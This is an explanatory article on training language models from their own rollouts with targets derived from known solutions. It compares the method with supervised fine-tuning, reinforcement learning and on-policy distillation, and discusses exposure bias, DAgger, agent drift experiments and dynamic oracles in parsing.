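# Training a model on its own rollouts with per-step supervision from a known solution, compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

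## What are the four ways of training, and what distinguishes them?

Solution-supervised rollout training trains a model on its own attempts at problems with known solutions. At every step of an attempt, including the steps after a mistake, the training procedure uses the known solution to derive a target for the next step and adjusts the model towards it. The literature has no single name for all the forms of this idea, some of which are older than today's language models. The form that spread in 2026 is usually called "on-policy self-distillation".

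Three better-known methods have much the same purpose. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce fixed solutions. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt a problem and rewards it when its answer is correct. On-policy distillation also has the model attempt the problem, and a second model, the teacher, supplies a target at each step.

### Policies, states and rollouts

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then draws one and appends it. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each next step in each state. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) defines the *state* as the prompt together with the text generated so far. The same token can therefore be right in one state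 and wrong in another. For example, 48 is correct after "8 × 6 =" but wrong after "7 × 6 =".

A *rollout* is a complete attempt that the model samples in this way. The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs under a given policy. It changes when the policy changes, because each token the model picks becomes part of the next state. The *known solution*, written $y^*$, is a reference answer or worked derivation available only during training.

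For the problem 17 × 6, the known solution reads "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102", and the model's rollout reads "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, 60 + 48 = 108". For simplicity, we treat every number as a single token. The two texts agree up to "7 × 6 =", so that state occurs in both. The state ending in "7 × 6 = 48" and every state after it occur only in the rollout. In a long derivation, though, the model's wording would drift away from the solution's within a line or two, so even the state just before the error would be missing from the solution.

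### Three choices that the names run together

Nie observes that the name of a training method usually conflates where the states come from with where the signal comes from. States are *on-policy* if the current model produced them and *off-policy* if anything else did, including an earlier version of the same model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a rollout goes stale as training continues. A teacher can score an old rollout again, which updates the signal, but its states are still the ones the old model visited.

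The model receives a signal at those states, which may be *dense* (given at every step) or *sparse* (a single score for the whole rollout). The signal may be one correct token, a probability for every token in the vocabulary, or a number.

The methods also differ in the source of the training signal, which is separate from its form. Two methods can both train the model on a full set of next-token probabilities, with one set derived from a stronger model's general ability and the other from a known solution. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO, had already split training methods into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. Its comparison covered SFT and several methods that learn from judgements of sampled responses, but not distillation.

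These choices are separate, since people have built methods that combine them in unusual ways. In *SAPD* (2026), a teacher that sees the current step of the reference solution supplies targets along the reference's fixed text, and the model never samples a rollout. The model therefore trains on the same states as in SFT, but with a signal much like the one in solution-supervised rollout training.

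### The four losses

A loss is the quantity that training minimizes. In the table, $x$ is the problem, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{y}$ is a rollout sampled from it. The subscript $<t$ means everything before position $t$. $D$ is a measure of the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, $\pi_T$ is a separate teacher, and $q$ is the method that turns the known solution into a target.

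| Method | States from | Signal | Derived from | Loss for one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the known solution | one correct token per step | $y^*$, copied | $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ |
| Reinforcement learning with an end reward | the model's rollouts | one score per rollout | $y^*$, as an answer key | $-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta}\, r(\hat{y}, y^*)$ |
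| On-policy distillation | the model's rollouts | target probabilities at every step | a separate teacher | $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta} \sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$ |
| Solution-supervised rollout training | the model's rollouts | a target at every step | $y^*$, applied to the state reached | $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim\pi_\theta} \sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$ |

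The SFT loss is cross-entropy. If the model gives 42 a probability of 0.5 in the state ending "7 × 6 =", that position adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. At a probability of 0.99, it adds about 0.01. The reward $r$ in reinforcement learning is typically 1 when the final answer matches $y^*$ and 0 otherwise.

The two distillation-style losses treat the model's sampled rollout as fixed text when computing the update, though their formulas don't show this. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. The update therefore improves the choice of next token in each state the rollout reached, but gives no credit for choosing tokens that lead to better states later. Reinforcement learning does give that credit, since its reward depends on how the whole rollout ends.

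Cross-entropy on a fixed token is also a special case of $D$, in which the target puts all its probability on that token. SFT and both distillation-style losses therefore share one formula and differ only in what is substituted into it. Song and Zheng write this formula with one variable for the policy that collects the states and another for the information the teacher sees. Only reinforcement learning with an end reward does not fit it.

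Three of the four methods use the known solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the on-policy self-distillation of the last row, compares how each method uses the same dataset of problems with solutions. SFT trains the model to imitate $y^*$. Reinforcement learning uses only the final answer in $y^*$, to check the model's own answer. On-policy self-distillation puts $y^*$ in the prompt of a copy of the model and uses that copy's next-token probabilities as $q$. Distillation from a separate teacher normally doesn't use $y^*$. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls distillation "information-symmetric" when teacher and student receive the same input and the teacher is simply the stronger model, and "information-asymmetric" when the teacher receives information that the student never does.

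The choices decide which gaps remain between training and use. A model trained by SFT sees only correct prefixes and must later continue its own, so its errors can compound. The other methods train on the model's own states and close that gap. Solution-supervised rollout training then opens a different one, because its targets rest on information that the model will not have in use. (Reinforcement learning relies on $y^*$ during training too, but a single right-or-wrong score passes on very little of what $y^*$ contains.)

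### Forward and reverse KL

$D$ is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and this comes in two directions. With $q$ for the target probabilities, $\pi$ for the model's, and a sum over all tokens $v$:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v \pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by its probability under the target, and reverse KL weights it by its probability under the model.

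An answer to 17 × 6 could reasonably begin with "10" (for 10 × 6) or "7" (for 7 × 6). Suppose the target gives each a probability of 0.5, while the model gives "10" 0.99 and "7" 0.01. Forward KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.61. Reverse KL is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), about 0.64. Forward KL is higher because it more heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to an opening that the target allows.

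In the state ending "7 × 6 =", the target gives 42 a probability of 0.99 and 48 a probability of 0.01, while the model gives each 0.5. The two KL values are swapped from the previous example, with forward KL at about 0.64 and reverse KL at about 1.61. Reverse KL is larger here because the model often produces 48, which has almost no probability under the target.

Methods with the same name can use different directions of KL divergence. Agarwal and colleagues write their basic on-policy loss with forward KL but allow others. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by an AI company, uses reverse KL. For self-distillation, Zhao and colleagues permit either direction or a blend. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, implement the same method with forward KL and a cap on how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute.

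The direction can matter more than the source of the states. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, took one distillation loss and varied the two independently, training small Llama students from larger Llama teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own rollouts and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL scored 71–73% in every setting they tried, whereas reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate. Their teachers saw no known solution, so the result bears only indirectly on solution-supervised training, but it is a good reason not to assume that on-policy states are worth their cost in every case. (On-policy states did help on harder variants of the arithmetic task.)

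### The same mistake under each method

Return to the rollout that writes 7 × 6 = 48.

With SFT, the model trains on the solution's text and never on this rollout. In the solution, the state ending "7 × 6 =" has the target 42. This corrects the model as directly as any method could, but only because the rollout and the solution happen to match up to that point. SFT gives no target for the state ending in 48.

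With reinforcement learning, the rollout ends in 108 and earns a reward of 0. GRPO compares this with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem. If six of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each failed rollout gets a score of (0 − 0.75)/0.43, about −1.73, and each successful one gets about +0.58. The basic form of GRPO, described in *DeepSeekMath*, applies a rollout's score to every token in it. The correct steps 10 × 6 = 60 and 60 + 48 = 108 therefore get the same −1.73 as the wrong one. The scores across the group sum to zero, so for rollouts of equal length, the effects on a step that all eight share roughly cancel out. The penalty then falls mainly on the 48, but only through comparison between attempts, because nothing in the failed rollout itself identifies the wrong step.

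With on-policy distillation, a competent teacher puts most of its probability on 42 in the state ending "7 × 6 =", so the model gets a precise correction there. The correction is less clear after the model writes 48, because the teacher has to continue from text that contains the error, and the most likely continuation of "60 + 48 =" is 108. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

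A teacher that continues from a student's wrong rollout can follow the student's error. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) took 85 wrong rollouts on problems that the teacher could usually solve, and had the teacher continue from longer and longer portions of them. The share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share ending in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correcting or Continuing?* that training in such states can reinforce the error, though their evidence for that mechanism is indirect.

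In solution-supervised rollout training, whatever supplies the target can take 42 from $y^*$ at the moment of the error, so it doesn't have to be good at multiplication. After the error, the target could be one of two things. A *consistent continuation* carries the 48 forward, so the next lines are 60 + 48 = 108. A *repair* gets the derivation back to 42, either openly ("wait, 7 × 6 is 42") or silently, by writing 60 + 42 on the next line. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts wrong steps into models' reasoning and sorts what they do next, counts both open and silent repairs as self-correction.

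The known solution does not settle which target is right, because it contains 42 and 102 but no line about what to write after 48. The designer of the method has to decide, or leave the decision to whatever computes $q$. If $q$ comes from a language model with $y^*$ in its prompt, a third target is possible, since the model may jump to the answer and favour 60 + 48 = 102.

A model shown the solution can take conclusions from it without deriving or checking them. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model the reference solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2%, but only to 75.8% when they excluded responses that had taken a necessary conclusion from the reference without deriving or checking it. Qiu and Agarwal also find that a model shown the solution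 often recovers after a student's error but rarely flags the error when asked.

A designer can also avoid the question by deleting the 48 and sampling again from "7 × 6 =". *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares this option with keeping the error and training on a corrective continuation. Deleting the error gives cleaner training text, but the model gets no practice at continuing from 48, which it will have to do whenever it makes that mistake in use.

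## What goes wrong when a model is trained only on states from a fixed solution?

SFT trains a model only on correct prefixes, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers in text generation call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If the model writes 7 × 6 = 48, it has to generalise from the correct prefixes it was trained on to produce the next token, and the training loss doesn't measure how well it does this.

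Imitation learning, which trains policies for robots, vehicles and games from an expert's demonstrations, had this problem long before language models. Its simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, collects the states an expert visited and the actions it took, and trains a policy to predict the actions from the states. SFT is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens and the expert is whoever wrote the known solution. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes how small errors lead such a policy off course. The gap between its behaviour and the expert's can be much larger than its error on the expert's own states, typically by a factor that depends on the number of steps.

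### How small errors compound

Suppose that a model makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step, as long as everything before that step is correct. Suppose also that it never recovers, and that every step from the mistake onwards costs 1. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-e)^t$, which is close to $te$ when $te$ is small. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives the expected cost:

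$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-e)^t\big)\;\approx\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} te\;=\;\frac{eT(T+1)}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{eT^2}{2}$$

If the model instead recovers immediately after each mistake, each step has an expected cost of $e$ and the total is $eT$. For $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the expected total is about 5 without recovery and 0.1 with it. Doubling $T$ roughly quadruples the total without recovery but only doubles it with recovery.

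Real models fall between these extremes. If a mistake takes $k$ steps to correct, the model spends about $eTk$ steps in error on average, or 0.5 steps when $k = 5$. The SFT loss does not measure $k$, because it covers only states in which no mistake has happened yet. Two models with the same loss on held-out solutions could therefore differ fiftyfold in how many steps they spend in error when they run on their own.

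The harm from a mistake also depends on how the task is scored. A maths problem graded only on its final answer carries a penalty of at most 1, however many lines are wrong. With the same $e$ and $T$ and no recovery, about 9.5% of rollouts would contain a mistake and fail, and that share grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The quadratic term appears only when penalties accumulate at every step, as they do for a car that has left the road. Recovery still helps under final-answer grading, since it can save some of the rollouts that would otherwise fail.

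### The bounds, and what recovery means

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of the quadratic result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Then

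$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

For the numbers above, the added cost is at most 10, twice the figure from the simple model. The bound is higher because $\epsilon$ is an average over steps, and the mistakes may all come at the start. A policy that goes wrong at the first step in 10% of rollouts, and nowhere else on the expert's path, has an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps. If each of those rollouts then gets all 100 steps wrong, the expected cost is 10, so the bound is tight.

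Kääriäinen (2006) studied a less contrived case, a sequence predictor trained with the previous correct output as its input. His formula for the expected number of mistakes, reproduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), gives about 4.7 for the same $T$ and $\epsilon$. The formula matches a process in which each slip flips the output between right and wrong. A second slip therefore undoes the first, but this happens too rarely to reduce the number of mistakes much.

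Ross and colleagues also give a bound for a policy whose error rate $\epsilon$ is an average over the states that the policy *itself* visits:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts from a rollout that the expert controls throughout and hands the steps to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and a disagreement adds at most $u$. Together, the $T$ handovers add at most $uT\epsilon$.

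This is the *recoverability* condition, and it concerns the task and the expert more than the learner. If an expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. After "7 × 6 = 48", a model can correct itself in a few tokens by writing "wait, 7 × 6 is 42". But if a software agent deletes the only copy of a file, practice in the states that follow won't bring the file back, so training has to prevent the deletion.

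The symbol $\epsilon$ also differs between the two bounds, measuring error on the expert's states in the $T^2$ bound and on the model's own states in the $uT$ bound. A model usually makes more errors on its own states, at least before it has trained on them. Replacing $T^2$ with $uT$ helps only if this training brings the error down to a level comparable to that on the expert's states.

### DAgger

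The 2011 paper introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to do this. It works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each recorded state, and use that action as the label.
4. Add these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
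5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best on validation.

The expert's label in step 3 doesn't change the rollout, which has already continued from the learner's own action. If the learner steers a car towards the verge, the expert labels that state "steer back", then labels the states even closer to the verge that the learner reached next. The dataset therefore gains corrections that no expert demonstration would contain.

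The expert can also share control during step 2, choosing each action in round $i$ with probability $\beta_i$, which falls towards zero over the rounds. This helps when early policies are so poor that they reach states a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, with the expert in control only in the first round, often performed best. With this schedule, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game, using labels from a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., using labels from a near-optimal planner.

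After enough rounds, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have a cost of at most $J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the single best policy in the class over the states from all rounds. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert well in those states, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true for large neural networks.

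DAgger is only partly on-policy, since it keeps training on states from earlier policies. Like on-policy distillation, it needs a target for the state that the learner actually reached. Getting these targets is the hard part, because an expert must be available to label any state, including very strange ones, whereas SFT needs only a file of solutions.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

DAgger's extra expense would be hard to justify if behaviour cloning did not really suffer from the quadratic penalty. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. They look at how the cost falls as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, instead of taking the error per step as given. Their main result for a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state, rests on these assumptions:

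- The expert's policy is one of the policies that the learner can represent. This is called *realizability*.
- The learner minimises log loss, the cross-entropy used in SFT, over $n$ complete and independent demonstrations.
- The total reward for a rollout lies between 0 and some number $R$.
- The complexity of the learner's policy class $\Pi$, which is $\log|\Pi|$ when the class is finite, does not grow with $T$. This is plausible when the same parameters serve every step, as in a language model, but not when each step has a separate policy.

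With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the task. If only the final answer earns a reward, $R$ is 1 and the shortfall does not depend on length.

A simplified version of the argument, in which every candidate policy is deterministic, shows why. Suppose a candidate departs from the expert somewhere in a share $p$ of rollouts. Until it departs, it visits the same states the expert would have visited, so the demonstrations can reveal the disagreement. The chance that none of $n$ demonstrations reveals it is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, it is 99% certain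 that every candidate that fits all the data departs from the expert in fewer than 0.2% of rollouts. Even if each departure ruins all of 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps per rollout is below 0.2.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose bound holds $\epsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows. In Foster and colleagues' setting, longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps. The same number of demonstrations can therefore lower the error per step as the task gets longer, which cancels one factor of $T$ in the older bound.

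They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, a learner that can consult the expert online on its own states cannot beat behaviour cloning with log loss in the worst case, even in benign environments. Because this is a worst-case result, such interaction could still help with particular kinds of policies or tasks.

The case for training on the model's own rollouts therefore depends on where the assumptions fail. For language models, the most doubtful assumption is realizability, which means that the learner can reproduce the expert's behavior. A small model often cannot reproduce the reasoning of a much stronger author. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) compares this to an expert who can walk a tightrope and a learner who will fall off, for whom demonstrations on the rope are of limited use. The paper proves that when the learner cannot match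 the expert, searching for a better policy over a broader set of states helps.

Realizability can also fail because the expert knows something that the learner does not. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) compared several artificial experts on the task of assigning arriving patients to physicians. One had full information, including about patients who had yet to arrive. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly with this expert. With experts that did not know the future, ordinary one-shot imitation already generalised well. Even with DAgger's gains, policies trained on the full-information expert were consistently worse than those trained on an expert that planned for several possible futures. A known solution resembles the full-information expert, because its author may have found the right approach after several failed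 attempts and written down only the one that worked.

Other assumptions fail in milder ways. Worked solutions are not deterministic, since a problem usually has many good ones. When the expert varies its choices, the guarantee gains a term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and depends on how much the reward varies with those choices. Fine-tuning also stops well short of fitting the data perfectly, and Ross and Bagnell's analysis applies again to a model with a persistent error rate.

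The theorem also treats expert-labelled episodes as the scarce resource, which is reasonable when a person has to label each one. If a program or a model can derive targets for any number of rollouts from a single solution, it is fairer to compare using a few solutions once each with applying the same solutions to many rollouts, and Foster and colleagues' result does not settle that comparison.

### Drift in software agents

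Agents that fix software bugs are well suited to studying compounding errors in language models because they work over dozens of turns. In each turn the agent reads files, runs commands or edits code, and everything it has done so far becomes part of its next state. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured how far such agents drift from the expert they imitate. The students were models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on trajectories from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

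The researchers ran each model 50 times on each of 10 problems. They used an embedding model to convert the full history at every turn into a vector, then computed a statistical distance between the students' vectors and the expert's at the same turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Distances between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low.

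This is good evidence that the states diverge, but weaker evidence that the divergence does harm. A student that reads the files in a different but sensible order also diverges from the expert, and the difference persists because the history keeps every earlier turn. It is easier to judge whether divergence does harm by looking at what happens when training includes the states it leads to.

Lauffer and colleagues tested this using *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts work on a bug, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the expert takes over and finishes. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The student therefore learns from expert actions that follow its own earlier turns.

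The 32-billion-parameter student was trained on 961 of these corrected runs and 961 ordinary expert runs. It resolved 39.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. That was 23 tasks (4.6 percentage points) more than a model trained on about 2,000 ordinary expert runs. The sampling error of a single score on 500 tasks is about two percentage points, so the gain is suggestive but not decisive. The mixture also outperformed training on corrected runs alone.

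A further test showed that the student's states were useful for learning what the expert would do next, but that at the larger size the student's own actions were poor training targets. The best 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.0%. Also training on the student's own turns in the same runs lowered the score to 31.8%, barely above the student's 31.2% before any of this training. Training on runs that the student had completed alone also made the larger model much worse, even though all of those runs had passed the tests. For the 7-billion-parameter student, including its own turns made no difference.

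### Relabelling every turn

An expert that takes over and finishes a run supplies targets for only the last part of it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the original algorithm more closely. At each turn, its method randomly picks either the student's action or the teacher's to carry out, and it picks the teacher's less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acts, and the student trains on those labels with cross-entropy. In a variant, the student controls the first part of a run and the teacher controls the rest, again with teacher labels throughout.

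The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code. The table gives the share of tasks each student resolved out of the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could run.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
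| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing turn by turn beat SFT by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. The comparison is fairly clean because the methods differ mainly in the states they train on. Both use actions from the same teacher and the same kind of loss.

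On-policy distillation, in which the student controls every turn, did worse than the mixture. After 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student resolved 13 of a fixed set of 100 tasks with on-policy distillation and 20 with the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start: a weak student's early runs soon become unproductive, so the teacher ends up supervising hopeless states. However, their on-policy distillation used reverse KL, while the mixture used cross-entropy on the teacher's actions. Experiments by Piskorz and colleagues showed that changing the loss can matter more than changing the states, so the gap may not be due to the cold start alone.

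Li and colleagues measured how closely the student agreed with the teacher on states the student had reached. This measure is closer to the $\epsilon$ in the linear bound than the embedding distances are. Under SFT, the reverse KL per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either form of mixed control, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under SFT could have occurred because longer training on the teacher's states made the student worse when acting on its own, or because of ordinary overfitting to the teacher's runs. A measurement on student-visited states cannot distinguish the two.

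In both sets of agent experiments, the expert was a stronger model that worked from the same history as the student and had no reference fix. The experiments therefore support training on the student's own states, but they do not test targets derived from a known solution. Lauffer and colleagues suggest privileged information, such as hints, as another possible source of expert runs.

### When the model's own prefixes make training worse

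*S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) reports a case in which training on correct prefixes worked better. The task is multi-step retrieval, in which a model must find several passages in a very long text, one after another. To answer "Where was the apple before the bathroom?", it might first find the sentence where John drops the apple, then the one where he goes to the bathroom, then the one where he goes to the office. Each choice depends on the passages already found, so a wrong early choice changes the state for all later ones.

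An earlier system, Beam Retriever, trains its later steps on passages the model selected itself, partly to avoid exposure bias. Hu and Ji compared this approach with a matched model trained on the correct earlier passages (*gold prefixes*), using questions that require three passages and up to 400,000 candidates, or about 10 million tokens. The model trained on its own selections scored a wrong passage above the right one in 12% of 100 test examples, against 4% for the model trained on gold prefixes. The model trained on its own selections found exactly the right passages for 99.4% of questions when there were 100 candidates, but for only 88.0% when there were 400,000.

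The difference was much smaller at the text length used in training, where the two approaches were within four percentage points of each other. The choice between them also mattered far less to S2LMR's success than the choice of wrong passages to train against. When Hu and Ji took the wrong passages from other questions instead of from the same text, the share of fully correct retrievals fell from 99% to 28%.

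Gold prefixes were safe here partly because retrieval takes only three steps, which leaves errors little room to compound. The expected number of wrong steps is about $6e$ without any recovery and $3e$ with immediate recovery, so exposure bias can at most double it. Over 100 steps, exposure bias could multiply it by about 50. Hu and Ji add that their training leaves a wide enough margin between right and wrong passages that a small error in the prefix rarely changes the next choice. Three-step retrieval therefore has little to gain from practice on the model's own states, and even modest noise in the targets can outweigh that gain.

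Hu and Ji trace that noise to wrong retrieval histories. Once the model has picked a wrong passage, the next passage in the correct chain may no longer be sensible to look for, since the clue that pointed to it is missing. A model trained to pick it anyway learns an association that the text does not support. In the multiplication example, this would mean pairing the state "60 + 48 =" from the model's rollout with the target 102 from the same position in the known solution. The state is on-policy, but the target belongs to a different state, so the model would learn that 60 + 48 is 102.

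## How can a known solution say what to do in a state it does not contain?

A known solution has a next step only for the states on its own path, and a rollout leaves that path at its first mistake. To train on the states that follow, a designer needs a rule (the $q$ in the loss for solution-supervised rollout training) that derives a target from the solution and the state reached. The simplest rule uses the solution's token at the same position, which is why the target after "60 + 48 =" is 102.

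### Targets tied to position

Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling* in 2015 as a remedy for exposure bias. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, describes the procedure, which goes through a training sequence one position at a time:

1. Train the model to predict the true token at this position from the current prefix.
2. Flip a biased coin to choose between the true token and one sampled from the model.
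3. Add the chosen token to the prefix and move to the next position.

The probability of keeping the true token falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the model starts with ordinary SFT and ends by training entirely on its own prefixes. The target in step 1 stays the same whatever the prefix contains.

Suppose the reference is ABCD and the model has written AAB. The target for the fourth position is D, which gives AABD. A better continuation is C and then D, which gives AABCD, the reference with one extra letter. The *edit distance* between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Writing C and then D keeps the final edit distance at 1, while writing D immediately raises it to at least 2. After the model adds or drops a token, every later target is misaligned with its text.

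Huszár proved that the method goes wrong even when nothing has shifted. Consider sequences of two tokens, with true distribution $P$ and model distribution $Q$. If $\lambda$ is the probability of keeping the true first token, scheduled sampling minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,Q_1)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z}\,\|\,Q_{2|z})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,Q_{2|z})$$

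Here $P_{2|z}$ is the distribution of the second token after the first token $z$, and $P_2$ is its overall distribution. The last term contains $P_2$ because the model sampled $z$ itself, so the true second token comes from a sequence that may have begun with a different token.

For example, suppose half of the training sequences are AB and half are CD. When the model samples A, the reference is equally likely to be AB or CD, so the target is B half the time and D the other half. With $\lambda=0$, the loss is lowest when the model gives B and D equal probability after either letter. Half of its outputs are then AD or CB, which never occur in the data. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss-minimizing model gives B a probability of 0.75 after A, and a quarter of its outputs are wrong. More data does not reduce these errors, so statisticians call the objective *inconsistent*.

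Huszár argues that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards learning which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the prefix. The method still contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár suggests that training may have stopped before the model reached this flawed optimum.

The proof matters less when each problem has exactly one solution text. The problem and the position then determine every token, so a model that ignores the prefix can in principle still predict them all. But it has to predict 102 from "17 × 6" and the position alone, without using the 60 and 42 it has just worked out.

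### Dynamic oracles in parsing

A better rule is to choose the action that leads to the best result the model can still reach after its mistakes. Researchers in natural-language parsing developed this idea early. A parser turns a sentence into a tree of phrases through a series of actions, which it usually cannot undo. The traditional *static oracle* supplies one standard series of actions for each correct tree (the "gold tree"), so it has no target for a state outside that series.

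Goldberg and Nivre introduced the *dynamic oracle* in papers from 2012 and 2013. *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser* (Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) defines it as an oracle that returns every optimal action for any state. An action is optimal if the best tree the parser can reach after taking it is no worse than the best tree it could reach before.

*Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (Cross and Huang, 2016) works through the sentence "I do like eating fish". The parser either *shifts*, which reads the next word, or *combines* its two most recent pieces of text. After either action, it decides whether the newest piece is a phrase. Suppose it has read as far as "eating" and wrongly combines "like" with "eating". It can no longer build the phrase "eating fish", because "eating" is now part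 of "like eating". It can still build "fish", "do like eating fish" and the whole sentence.

The oracle finds the optimal actions by looking for the smallest gold phrase that contains the newest piece, "like eating", and that the parser can still build. This is "do like eating fish", which extends past "like eating" on both sides. The parser may therefore shift "fish" or combine "do" with "like eating", since neither action rules out a gold phrase that is still possible. If it combines them, the newest piece becomes "do like eating", and shifting is then the only optimal action, because adding "I" first would make "do like eating fish" impossible as well.

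Cross and Huang prove that following these actions produces every gold phrase that is still possible and no wrong ones. The resulting tree has the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) that the parser can still achieve. The oracle teaches the parser to limit the damage from the original mistake but never repairs the mistake itself, because the parser has no action for doing so.

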